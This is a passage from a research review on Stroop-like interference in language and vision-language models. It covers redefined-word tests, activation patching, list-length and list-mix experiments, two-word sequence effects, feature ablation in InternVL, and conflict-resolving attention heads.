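In the doctor example, Gemma 2 2B gave "forest" a lead over "hospital" of 16.64 with neutral words and 8.03 with "doctor", so interference was 8.61. "Forest" was about 17 million times as likely as "hospital" with neutral words and still about 3,000 times as likely in the conflict version. An accuracy test that compared the two answers would have missed the interference because "forest" was more likely in both versions.

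Wang tested 11 model versions, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 176 items, each in four wordings. Average interference was positive in every version, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71, so the familiar meaning cut the odds of the right answer over the distractor by a factor of roughly 4 to 15. Individual observations varied considerably. In the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B, 39 per cent of them showed no interference or reversed interference.

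If learned associations cause the interference, stronger associations should cause more of it. People broadly fit this pattern. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that children who cannot yet read show little Stroop interference, and that it grows as reading becomes automatic. Wang measured the strength of each association by how much a model preferred "hospital" to "forest" when the prompt contained no redefinition. With controls for factors such as word frequency and model size, each additional unit of that preference was associated with about 0.11 units more interference on the same logarithmic scale.

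The relationship is real but shallow. Without the controls, the slope is 0.086, so the full range of preferences, some 20 units, corresponds to a difference of only 1.7 units in interference. It also differs by type of item:

| New meaning | Example | Average interference | Slope on strength of association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | small means big | 1.16 | 0.03 (not reliable) |
| Unrelated | doctor means forest | 3.97 | 0.20 |
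| Another sense or entity | jaguar means car | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Technical sense | thread means process | 2.54 | 0.19 |

Opposites most resemble Stroop stimuli, because the distractor and the right answer are competing values on the same dimension. They produced the least interference, and it did not reliably depend on the strength of the association. This may be because the prompts for opposites asked for a synonym, while all the others asked for a related word.

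Wang then used activation patching, in which a researcher copies a model's internal states from one run into another and sees how the output changes. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Wang copied states from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt for opposites such as "small means big". Let *M* be the lead of the right answer, measured on the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The share of the lost lead that a patch recovers is

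*R* = (*M* patched − *M* conflict) / (*M* neutral − *M* conflict)

Patching three places together recovered nearly everything, with average *R* between 0.92 and 1.06. The places were the word being defined ("small"), its new meaning ("big") and the word in the later question ("small" again). The best pair of places recovered 0.59 to 0.89 at the same point in the network.

"Small" occupies two of the three patched positions, and the two prompts differ only there, so patching those positions early in the network is almost the same as replacing the conflict prompt with the neutral one. The third position, the new meaning "big", is more informative because that word appears in both prompts. When Wang took the state for "big" from a different item and left the other two patches unchanged, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery became negative in every model.

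Both kinds of patch lowered the familiar distractor's score, but they differed in their effect on the correct answer. Its score fell by 7.7 to 16.9 points with the wrong state for "big", taken from another item. With the matching state, it fell by at most 7.0 points, and by less than 2 in four of the five models. Weakening the distractor was therefore not enough to restore the correct answer's lead if the correct answer also lost support. The wrong state also carries information about another word, so some of that loss may reflect a wrong meaning rather than a broken link between "small" and "big".

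A test of conflict adaptation should therefore record the probabilities of both the ink color and the word. In Botvinick and colleagues' model, control strengthens the path from the ink color to the answer. If a language model only lowered the word's probability after a conflict, that would be a different mechanism.

### Interference and model size

Larger models generally show less interference on the standard Stroop task, but the evidence that interference declines steadily with size is weak. Wang and colleagues found that on ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, small models were less accurate on incongruent items than on congruent ones, while large models were about equally accurate on both. They also used "squared" tasks, which add a second conflict to every item. Small models performed at chance on both kinds of item, while large models scored above chance on congruent items and below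 chance on incongruent ones. Averaged over all models, accuracy on the squared Stroop task was 59.1 per cent for congruent items and 36.6 per cent for incongruent ones.

Wang and colleagues compare this with people who have to answer at a set time. People guess if they have less than about 200 milliseconds, show strong interference up to about 400, and mostly overcome it after that. On this analogy, a large model facing a hard task resembles a person in the middle period, and the dip below chance is a sign of genuine conflict processing. The dip does show that the misleading feature influences the large models, but a model that always answered from that feature would fall even further below chance without resolving any conflict. Even the largest models did not recover on the squared tasks as people eventually do.

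In the text version, the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters showed interference close to that of people, averaging 4.3 points above the human figure, with an uncertainty range from 3.1 points below it to 14.2 above. They still answered with the word 8.9 points more often than people did, although only four of the nine showed this excess. Across all 54 models, Hou and colleagues found no reliable linear relationship between interference and the logarithm of model size. The small gap between the largest models and people could reflect the models' size or their particular families and training methods.

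The redefined words suggest that training does matter. Wang tested two families at two sizes, each with and without training to follow instructions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), no instruction training | 2.31 | 2.71 |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), no instruction training | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), instruction-trained | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), instruction-trained | 2.56 | 1.31 |

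Interference rose with size in the models without instruction training and fell with size in the instruction-trained models. Two families are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A larger model has learned both stronger associations and better ways of using its prompt, and instruction training may make it rely more on the prompt. Greater size does not help with every task, since models with 70 and 72 billion parameters scored in the same 40 to 60 per cent range as the small ones on the letter-based flanker task.

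### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that were small or already old when the experiments appeared. The redefinition experiment used models with at most 9 billion parameters, the open models of Teker and colleagues date from 2024 or earlier, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed models. The most recent commercial systems tested are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) included both among the 16 models in *What Color Is the Text?* and ran the commercial ones in April and May 2026. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026.

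Zhao and colleagues showed models colour words in mismatched colours and asked "What color is the text?" They put the question in the prompt, as usual, or in the image, above the coloured word. The table gives the share of answers that named the word rather than its colour, for the more similar-looking colour pairs.

| Model | Question in the prompt | Question in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 14.0% |
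| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 34.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0% | 78.5% |

All 16 models named the word more often when the question was in the image, though the two newest commercial models did so less than most.

These percentages are not comparable with those from the other experiments, because there were no congruent trials and the 59 possible colours included denim, bronze and puce. Exact accuracy was therefore very low, at 7.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 with the question in the prompt. A model might also name the word by accident when the word and the ink were similar shades, so Zhao and colleagues grouped the colours into 11 basic families and kept only the pairs from different families. With the question in the image, models then named the right family on 38.4 per cent of trials and the word's family on 21.6 per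 cent. Models did therefore sometimes give the word's colour instead of the ink's, though less often than the figures for some individual models suggest.

They also tried warning three open models about the Stroop effect in the prompt. The warning reduced the share of trials on which Qwen3-VL-8B named the word from 44.5 to 4.0 per cent. Its accuracy rose only from 0.5 to 3.0 per cent, because it mostly gave other wrong colours instead. The fine distinctions between colours explain some of those errors. Still, much like Wang's unsuccessful patches, the warning suppressed the wrong answer without restoring the right one.

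## An experiment on list composition and list length

The image experiments described so far showed one coloured word at a time, so the mix of trials could not affect their results. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, placed up to 40 coloured words in one image and varied the number of words and whether they matched their ink. The paper appeared as a preprint in early 2025 and in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026.

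GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each image with an instruction either to name the ink colours or to read the words. The lists had 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 items and came in five kinds:

- colour words that all matched their ink
- colour words that all mismatched their ink
- a mixture of matching and mismatching colour words
- office words, which name no colour
- rows of Xs, each as long as a colour word

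### Longer lists

On lists of up to five words, both models performed roughly as people do, reading the words almost perfectly and naming mismatched inks slightly less accurately. Longer lists of mismatched words were much harder for them. The accuracies below come from the PNAS Nexus press release and, for 20 words, from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Multiplying each accuracy by the length of the list gives the average number of inks the model named correctly.

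| All-mismatched list | Accuracy | Inks named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5 words | 91% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, 10 words | 57% | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o, 20 words | 22% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o, 40 words | 15% | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 words | 76% | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 words | 24% | 9.6 |

Patel (2025), posting on Bluesky as suketupatel.bsky.social, compared these results with those of people, who can stay 97 per cent accurate over 1,500 words.

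GPT-4o named about five ink colors correctly per list, regardless of the list's length. It may have started each list correctly and then switched to reading the words, with each error making another more likely. But correct answers scattered through the list would produce the same averages, so accuracy at each position would be more informative than overall accuracy.

A build-up of its own errors cannot fully explain Claude's poor performance on the 40-word list. A model writes its answers in order, so if only its earlier answers mattered, its first 20 answers to a 40-word list should be about as good as its answers to a 20-word list. Claude would then get about 15 of those first 20 right, but it averaged fewer than 10 correct answers on the whole 40-word list. The longer image must have hurt its performance well before the twentieth answer.

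### Seeing the ink and keeping one's place

Patel and colleagues had good controls for the possibility that 40 words might be too small to see or that a model might lose its place among them. When they asked the models to read the words in the same images, accuracy was close to 100 per cent, so the models could make out the lettering and follow the order. The models also scored perfectly on rows of Xs, which shows that they could see the ink colours. According to heise, accuracy dropped somewhat at 40 items even on matching colour words, though the journal abstract still calls it excellent.

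Losing one's place also doesn't explain why accuracy on mismatched words in the mixed lists was near zero. If a list uses six ink colours equally often, in random order, a model that names the ink of some other item will still be right about 17 per cent of the time. Reading the words instead of naming their ink would produce accuracy near zero.

The office words also lowered accuracy. In Patel's early account, the models correctly named the inks of 75 per cent of office words, compared with 57 to 75 per cent of mismatched colour words and 100 per cent of the rows of Xs. A readable word evidently caused errors even when it named no colour, so some of the loss on mismatched words may have little to do with competition between two colours. The lowest mismatched score was 43 percentage points below the score for rows of Xs, but only 18 points below the score for office words.

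Another test suggests that the models' problem was not simply a failure to recognise the task. Patel and colleagues gave Claude an image of ten mismatched words with no instruction. Claude identified the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got only seven of the ten colours right. This shows that a model can describe the test correctly and still make the errors it is designed to provoke, although Claude was not failing to follow an instruction, since it had received none.

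### Mixed lists

The comparison between all-mismatched and mixed lists bears on the proportion congruency effect. According to the press release, accuracy on mismatched words fell to near zero when the list also contained matching words. People also show more interference when more of the words match.

The published accounts disagree about some of the figures. PsyPost gives GPT-4o's accuracy on "incongruent" trials as 1 per cent at both 20 and 40 words, and Claude's as 10 per cent at 40. The press release, TechRadar and Patel's own posts all give 15 and 24 per cent for the 40-word mismatched lists. PsyPost's lower figures probably describe the mismatched words in mixed lists, which would fit the press release and heise's figure of 0 per cent for mixed lists of 40. On that assumption, the comparison looks like this:

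| | All-mismatched list | Mismatched words in a mixed list | Difference in percentage points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20 words | 22% | 1% | 21 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o, 40 words | 15% | 1% | 14 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 words | 24% | 10% | 14 | 1.0 |

A floor effect cannot have created these differences. Accuracy in the mixed lists had almost no room to fall, so the floor would make the gap look smaller than it is. The floor also makes the size of the gap uncertain, especially in log-odds. If GPT-4o had named 3 per cent of the inks correctly in the mixed lists instead of 1 per cent, its log-odds differences would shrink by 1.1. Ten-word lists would give a better estimate, because GPT-4o scored 57 per cent on the mismatched ones, so its accuracy could have risen or fallen a lot.

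The comparison also covers only half of the proportion congruency effect. The full effect compares the accuracy gap between matching and mismatching words across two lists, and an all-mismatched list has no matching words. If accuracy on matching words also fell in the mixed lists, they may just have been harder overall. That seems unlikely, because these models read very well and a model that reads the word gets every matching item right.

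The result also depends on how the lists were mixed. heise describes matching and mismatching words as alternating. If they strictly alternated, half of the words matched, and every mismatched word after the first item followed a matching one. In an all-mismatched list, every word after the first follows a mismatched one. The influence of the previous item could therefore explain the whole difference between the lists, without any effect of the proportion. Sorting the mixed-list answers by the preceding item would separate the two explanations only if the order was irregular, and near-zero accuracy would leave few correct answers to compare. Hu found an effect of the previous trial, but in images with only two words.

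### Why the mixture might be harder

Conflict monitoring is one possible explanation, since constant mismatches would keep attention to the ink high and matching words would let it relax. But attention should then also build up over a long run of mismatches, and accuracy fell steeply as those runs got longer. The journal abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes "a failure to up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference". That phrase refers to the decline over longer lists, not to a test of whether one trial affects the next. The decline is evidence against adaptation strong enough to offset the greater difficulty of a longer image, but that difficulty could be hiding a weaker adjustment.

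Contingency learning is a simpler possible explanation. If half of the words in a mixed list match, "red" is the best single guess whenever RED appears, but in an all-mismatched list that guess is always wrong. Contingency learning would therefore make mismatched words harder in the mixed list, and only a version of the experiment with diagnostic words could rule it out.

Guessing could contribute too. A model that used only the fact that the words never matched the ink could rule out the word and pick another colour. It would be right 20 per cent of the time with six colours and 14 per cent with eight, close to the models' scores on 40 mismatched words. In a 2025 conference abstract, Patel and colleagues described the decline as heading "toward chance levels". In a mixed list the word is sometimes right, so a model could not improve its odds by ruling it out. The wrong answers would show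 whether the models were guessing, because a guessing model would often name a colour that is neither the word nor the ink.

Task inference gives less consistent predictions. If the models inferred the task from their own answers, the all-mismatched lists should have been harder, because most answers in the long lists were wrong and each one that named the word was evidence that the task was to read the words. Instead, the all-mismatched lists were easier. But the models saw the whole image before answering, and an image in which no word matches its ink clearly looks like a Stroop test, as Claude's response without instructions illustrates. Matching words could make the task less obvious. An experimenter could check this by naming the Stroop test in the instruction for both kinds of list. If the gap then disappeared, the mismatched words had probably been helping the models recognise the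 task.

### Whether transformers lack executive control

Patel and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' design. In their view, human attention combines three systems: alerting, which keeps a person ready to respond; orienting, which selects where to look; and executive control, which settles conflicts between responses. Transformers have a mechanism called attention but nothing built specifically for executive control. Patel told PsyPost that a human goal can suppress an automatic response from the outset, whereas transformer attention can only impose a "soft constraint" on it.

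Transformer attention can suppress an item almost completely, although its weights never reach zero. If one item's score is 20 below another's, its weight is about two billionths as large. The harder problem in a Stroop image is that the word and the ink are in the same place. A model that ignored that part of the image would lose both, so it has to extract the colour from representations that also carry the word. Teker and colleagues found that CLIP represents ink weakly, which suggests that some of the difficulty could arise there, before any control over the answer is possible.

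Accuracy in the experiment also varied widely between transformers. On lists of 20 mismatched words, Claude was right 76 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 22 per cent. Differences in training, size or image processing must account for that gap. Every transformer might still fail at some list length, but the architecture does not determine that length.

Training can also produce something like the missing mechanism. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024) examined transformers with no special structure for memory. In people, circuits linking the frontal cortex with the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, are thought to act as gates that select what enters working memory and what a person uses from it to respond. As the title indicates, transformers trained on human working-memory tasks developed operations resembling these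 gates. The tasks did not involve colour words, but the result weakens the argument that a model without a built-in control system cannot acquire one.

Patel accepts part of this objection. The article describes the limitation as "inherent to the architectural constraints of transformer-based LLMs", but in the interview Patel said, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." Patel expects that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, but would still regard the result as gating for one task, learned through sheer exposure, rather than a general form of control.

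The narrower claim that remains is testable. Researchers could train a model on long lists of mismatched colour words and then give it conflicts it had not practised, such as naming objects with the wrong words written over them. If the improvement carried over, it would be hard to defend calling it task-specific. The contrast with people is also weaker than it first appears, since Patel says that people also develop the ability to hold on to a goal over time.

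### Models that write code

Some models can avoid the problem. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode can write and run a program that does the Stroop task flawlessly. A program can read the colour values of the pixels without recognising any words, so the words don't interfere with identifying the ink colour. Patel compares this to a person blurring their vision to avoid reading, but points out that the models do not consistently use code.

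Patel is right to exclude such answers when measuring interference, though someone who only wants a correct list of colours has no reason to object to them. Patel also counts step-by-step written reasoning as a way of avoiding the task, which is harder to accept. A model that reasons in words still has to get the ink colour from its own representation of the image, so the written word can still mislead it. Reasoning may nevertheless help it keep to the instruction. De Langis and colleagues conclude from their tests that reasoning models often do not yet fully make up for weak attentional control, but may be able to in future.

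### Newer models

When the article came out, many readers on Reddit objected that its main results came from outdated models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, yet the article at one point calls them "state of the art". Patel and colleagues had run further tests in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a smaller sample and found only "slight" improvements over the older models. The press release also describes the results as similar. These tests answer the objection as it stood in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

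In a more recent experiment with a different task, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 still sometimes named the word instead of the ink color. They used single words, so they did not test whether performance collapses over a long list. Determining whether the leading models of late 2026 still fail in this way would require testing them on the same lists with the same controls.

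## An experiment on consecutive trials

In a long list of coloured words, the effect of the whole list is hard to separate from that of the previous word. To study the previous word alone, Hu put just two coloured words in each image and asked models to name both inks. Of the 13 models, 12 gave the correct ink of a mismatched second word a higher probability when the first word was also mismatched. Hu presented this result at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as consistent with conflict adaptation. The first word clearly affects these models, but it is much less certain that it does so by changing how they handle conflict.

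### Two words per image

The words and inks came from six colours: red, blue, green, yellow, pink and brown. The two halves of an image never shared a colour, whether as word or ink.

| Sequence | Example | Images per arrangement | Different colours in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | RED in red, BLUE in blue | 30 | 2 |
| CI | RED in red, BLUE in green | 120 | 3 |
| IC | RED in blue, GREEN in green | 120 | 3 |
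| II | RED in blue, GREEN in yellow | 360 | 4 |

These are all the sequences the rules allow. There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 II images, because the first word can be any of six, its ink any of five, the second word any of four and its ink any of three. Each of the 30 mismatched pairs of word and ink appears in second position in 4 CI images and 12 II images, so the colour pairs are no harder in one condition than in the other.

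The design deals well with the two confounds in the human experiments. The two items share no colour, so a model cannot gain from a repeated word, ink or answer. It can also learn almost nothing about contingencies, because a single earlier item cannot show which ink usually goes with the second word.

Hu instructed the models to name the ink colour of each word in order, not to read the words, and to answer in exactly two words. Hu measured the log probability of the correct second colour. The 13 open models came from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families. Each saw every sequence twice, once with the words side by side and once with one above the other, and the arrangement made no meaningful difference.

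If the direction of the effect in each model were a coin flip, 12 or more of the 13 models would show the effect in the predicted direction about once in 600 attempts. But models from the same family probably share whatever causes the effect, so the 13 results are not independent tests.

The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, named every ink colour correctly, and Hu suspects a ceiling effect. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a ceiling effect shrinks a difference towards zero without reversing it. Qwen2.5 VL 32B was also perfect in every condition, yet its difference was in the usual direction. The remaining difference was so small that some trivial influence could have determined its sign.

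### Half of the sequence effect

Hu defines conflict adaptation as better performance on II than on CI, which is only half of the sequence effect. The paper plots the scores for all four kinds of sequence but reports no test of the full effect.

For scores where higher is better, the full effect can be rearranged as

(CC − CI) − (IC − II) = (II − CI) − (IC − CC)

In the experiment, II − CI was positive in 12 models. But a mismatched first word might make the second word easier whether or not the second word is also mismatched. IC − CC would then be positive too, and the full effect could be zero.

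This is unlikely for one model, InternVL 3.5 4B. It made Stroop errors, answering with the word instead of the ink, on 17.5 per cent of CI images and 2.5 per cent of II images. To cancel this difference of 15 percentage points, its accuracy on congruent second words would have to be 15 points higher in IC images than in CC images, and so at most 85 per cent in CC images. That would be surprising, because a model gets a congruent word right whether it reads the word or names the ink. Measured in percentage points, this model probably does show a sequence effect. The same argument doesn't work for models that make almost no errors.

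The congruent words are also where conflict monitoring and task inference make different predictions, so comparing only II with CI cannot distinguish the two accounts. That comparison is also a poor guide to whether models resemble people. In the four-colour experiment with spoken answers, people were slower on II trials than on CI trials, so they would have shown reverse conflict adaptation by the definition used for the models.

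### The extra colour and the first answer

An II image contains four different colours and a CI image only three. Suppose that a model avoids the colours in the first half of the image and, when unsure, spreads its probability evenly over the rest of the six colours. A CI image leaves five candidates and an II image leaves four, so the probability of the correct colour rises from 20 to 25 per cent. This is a gain of 0.22 on the logarithmic scale, and conflict plays no part in it. The model would gain the same amount between CC and IC, so the full formula would remove this influence. The extra colour could also lower the probability of the correct colour by giving the model one more wrong answer to choose from, and then the comparison would understate the benefit of an earlier mismatch.

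Hu says the experiment's main limitation is instead that conflict may help a model understand what the task requires. The images alone seem unlikely to help in this way, because the instruction is explicit and a CI image also is recognisable as a Stroop test from the mismatch in its second word.

The first answer is a more likely source of the observed result. When the model reaches the second word, its prompt contains an example of the correct task if the image is II, but only an ambiguous example if it is CI. Inferring the task from this example would be enough to produce that result.

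Hu does not specify whether the models wrote the first answer themselves. If they did, some II images would have had a wrong first answer that favoured reading. Supplying the correct answer would remove that variation. Asking for only the second ink would test the explanation directly, because if II still beat CI without a first answer, the example could not be the cause. In the long lists described earlier, accuracy fell as mismatches accumulated, which is some evidence against a strong benefit from earlier mismatches.

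The placement of the instructions also makes the answering stage worth examining. Some models do not accept a system prompt, the block of instructions that normally precedes a conversation, so they received shorter instructions after the image. A language model that processes its input strictly in order would then have encoded both words before it reached the task. The first word could not have led it to strengthen ink naming while it processed the second. It could have done so only afterwards, or it could have affected the second word for reasons unrelated to the task. Comparing the size of the effect when the instructions come before the image and when they come after it would help to show at which stage the effect arises.

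The existing images allow another control. The models receive both words at once, so a mismatch in the second word might help them name the first. An experimenter could test this by comparing scores for the first answer in IC and II images. If the effect were about the same size in both directions, it would come from the words being next to each other, regardless of their order. If a mismatch in the first word helped with the second but not the reverse, the effect would be much closer to what psychologists measure with trials separated in time.

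### Features for word, ink and conflict

Hu also looked for the effect inside InternVL 3.5 4B, using transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the numbers inside a layer as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and researchers hope that each active feature stands for something recognisable. A transcoder is a version that imitates the computation a layer performs. Michael Hanna and colleagues had released transcoders for Qwen 3 4B, the language model on which this InternVL model is built. Hu acknowledges that the features might not fit InternVL exactly, because its further training changed the weights.

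To find features for red ink, Hu averaged each feature's activity over images where only the first ink was red, then subtracted its average over images with no red at all. Hu found features for the word RED in the same way, then linked features that tend to be active on the same tokens and called each connected group a "supernode".

Both searches found an early and a late group of features. The early group spans layers 3 to 15 for the word but only layers 8 to 11 for the ink, and both late groups lie in layers 19 to 33. The word group has more features in the early layers, and the ink group has more in the late layers. Hu compares this with how people read more automatically than they name colours. Feature counts only weakly support that comparison, because a tool may split one strong signal into a few features and a weak signal into many.

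The conflict subtraction was the average for II images minus the average for CI images. Both kinds of image have a mismatched second word, so the conflict on that word largely cancels out, leaving the effect of the first word, including its mismatch and the additional colour. This is a reasonable way to look for a trace of earlier conflict, but it has the same confounds as the behavioural comparison.

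The search found a group of features in layers 24 and 25, about two thirds of the way through the network, that were more active in II images. The search selected features for this difference, so the difference is not independent evidence. Switching the features off gave stronger evidence. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts and had no clear description, and Hu suggests that they serve general functions.

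### Removing the conflict-related group

Setting the group's features to zero made Stroop errors far more common.

| | Stroop errors, CI | Stroop errors, II | Difference in percentage points | Odds ratio, CI to II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 17.5% | 2.5% | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| After removal | 59.2% | 20.8% | 38.4 | 5.5 |

Each odds ratio is the odds of a Stroop error in CI images divided by the odds in II images. The ratio is (17.5/82.5) / (2.5/97.5) = 8.3 before removal and (59.2/40.8) / (20.8/79.2) = 5.5 afterwards.

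With the group removed, the odds of a Stroop error were still 5.5 times as high in CI images as in II images. They should have been equal if the first word influenced errors only through the group. The gap in log-odds fell from 2.11 to 1.71, so about four fifths of it remained. The gap in percentage points more than doubled, but much of that increase reflects how far the CI error rate had risen from near zero.

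Removing the group had a much larger effect on the overall level of errors, multiplying the odds of a Stroop error by 6.8 in CI images and by 10.2 in II images. The group therefore matters much more for naming the ink colour of a mismatched word than for the benefit of an earlier mismatch. In terms of Botvinick and colleagues' model, it behaves more like steady support for colour naming than like control that rises after conflict.

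Even the fall in the odds ratio from 8.3 to 5.5 may mean little. If the II figure comes from the 360 images of one arrangement, an error rate of 2.5 per cent is nine errors. The original ratio would have been 6.2 with three more errors and 12.5 with three fewer.

An abstract for the workshop describes the group as "causally necessary for conflict resolution". That is too strong, because without the group the model still avoided the word in about four fifths of II images.

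 In that abstract, Hu also reports the three- to eightfold rise in errors, which fits a large contribution better than a necessary one.

Removal had little effect on congruent words, so it did not simply break the model. But the model could get every congruent word right by reading it, even if it had lost the ability to name inks. Rows of coloured Xs would be a better control, because the model could not get the answer by reading them. After removal, the model also sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which it had never done before. This hints that removal damaged how the model follows the instruction, beyond any change in how it weighs the word against the ink.

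A more direct test would leave the features on and swap their values between conditions. Removing the features sets them to zero, which is unusual for features that are active so often, so it may disturb the model in ways that natural variation does not. If copying the group's activity from II images into matching CI images reduced Stroop errors from 17.5 per cent towards 2.5, that would show that the group carries the benefit of the earlier mismatch.

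### Conflicts between image and text

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) studied how models resolve a conflict within a single question. They paired photographs with false captions, such as a photograph of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four vision-language models to report either the image or the caption. Accuracy fell in nearly every case, mostly because the models reported the wrong source.

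They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states. The probes could recover the content of both the image and the caption, and in the last layers they could detect almost perfectly whether the two agreed. The models therefore often gave the wrong answer even though their internal states contained the information that there was a conflict. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that linear probes could identify several kinds of conflict during extended reasoning, with scores of 93 to 99 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50.

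Finding information in a model with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* found a conflict signal that a probe could read in the middle layers of one model, LLaVA-OV-7B. The attention patterns linked to detecting a conflict and to resolving it diverged at different stages. Conflict monitoring requires detection, resolution, and a connection between them that lasts until the next trial.

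Hua and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-VL that select the answer. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. Multiplying the output of single heads by ten gave these accuracies on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Pascal VOC:

| | Report the image, CIFAR-10 | Report the image, Pascal VOC | Report the caption, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
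| Unchanged model | 34.5% | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| Router head amplified | 44.5% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image head amplified | 47.5% | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption head amplified | 24.8% | 73.5% | 96.3% |

The router head favours whichever source the instruction specifies, while the image and caption heads favour their own source regardless of the instruction. The same distinction would clarify what the group in InternVL does. If the group supports the instructed task, removing it should also make the model worse at reading mismatched words. If it specifically favours ink, removing it should leave reading intact or improve it.

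Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, made a comparison of this kind with recoloured objects. When shown a blue strawberry, five models could usually name its colour in the picture, but they were right only 18 to 56 per cent of the time when asked what colour strawberries usually are. When a model answered both questions correctly, disabling a small set of heads changed 68 to 96 per cent of the answers from knowledge but only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers about the picture. The models therefore needed these heads mainly to override their default of answering from the picture.

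That resembles the result in InternVL, where removing the group pushed the model back towards reading the word and did not affect congruent words. The location is also similar, since the decisive layers for the strawberry question began between 52 and 76 per cent of the way through the network. However, the defaults differ, because visual input overrides stored knowledge in the strawberry question, whereas the word and the ink in a Stroop image are both visual input.

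Lietzow and colleagues point out that their main comparison changed the question but kept the picture fixed, so it may partly reflect how a model handles the two questions. They propose crossing both questions with both kinds of picture to test whether the heads do anything extra when there is a conflict. The two-word Stroop experiment needs its CC and IC conditions for the same reason.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes controls that the InternVL experiment lacks. Models completed sentences about pictures that contradict common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun, where the usual ending is "moon". LLaVA-NeXT-7B ranked the usual ending above the pictured one in 27 per cent of cases. Adjusting the attention of 20 heads that favoured the usual ending and 20 that favoured the pictured one raised that share to 74 per cent, and the reverse adjustment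 lowered it to 16 per cent.

The same adjustment to 100 randomly chosen heads made no substantial difference. Suppressing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on a standard test of whether objects are present in a photograph. Equivalent tests in InternVL would be to remove random features that are active equally often, and to check colour naming without a competing word.

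A slow ink signal could also contribute to Stroop errors. In InternVL, the early features for ink began several layers later than those for the word. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that models tend to accept new information about things named in text but fall back on stored knowledge about things shown in images. They attribute this to a similar delay in processing images, which leaves the usual recall of facts unsuppressed. Written reasoning did not appear to close the gap between text and images.

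These experiments concern conflict within one question, and none compares a question that follows a conflict with one that does not. The two-word Stroop experiment also seems to have no published replication. The closest later work, by Teker and colleagues, used single words. It found that prompt wording had a strong influence, which is a good reason to repeat the two-word test with several instructions.

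## Experiments on the mix and order of examples in a prompt

Few experiments have put several Stroop trials in one prompt, but researchers have varied the examples in prompts for other tasks since at least 2021. Most of these are classification tasks, in which the prompt lists short texts with their labels and ends with a new text for the model to label. In Stroop terms, an example is congruent if the model's habit and the intended rule give it the same label, and incongruent if they give it different ones. This comparison fits some of the experiments well and others badly.

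### Examples that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used the design closest to a Stroop list in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples, each labelled 0 or 1. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for the sentiment or the subject. They then tested the models on texts that would be labelled differently under the two rules, such as positive restaurant reviews.

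All 16 examples in these prompts were congruent, so the answers to the incongruent test texts show which rule each model used by default. Both models strongly preferred sentiment to rules based on length, punctuation or single words. Si and colleagues then replaced half of the examples with incongruent ones, which fitted only the rule they wanted the model to use. The table gives the share of test answers that followed that rule, averaged over several tasks.

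| Intended rule | Model | No incongruent examples | 8 of 16 incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's usual one | davinci | 39.5% | 52.4% |
| The task's usual one | text-davinci-002 | 59.1% | 68.5% |
| An alternative, such as text length | davinci | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| An alternative, such as text length | text-davinci-002 | 30.5% | 51.6% |

Incongruent examples improved performance on incongruent test items by 9 to 21 percentage points, which is consistent with a list-wide proportion congruency effect. There were no congruent test items, so the other half of the effect, how incongruent examples change performance on congruent items, was not tested.

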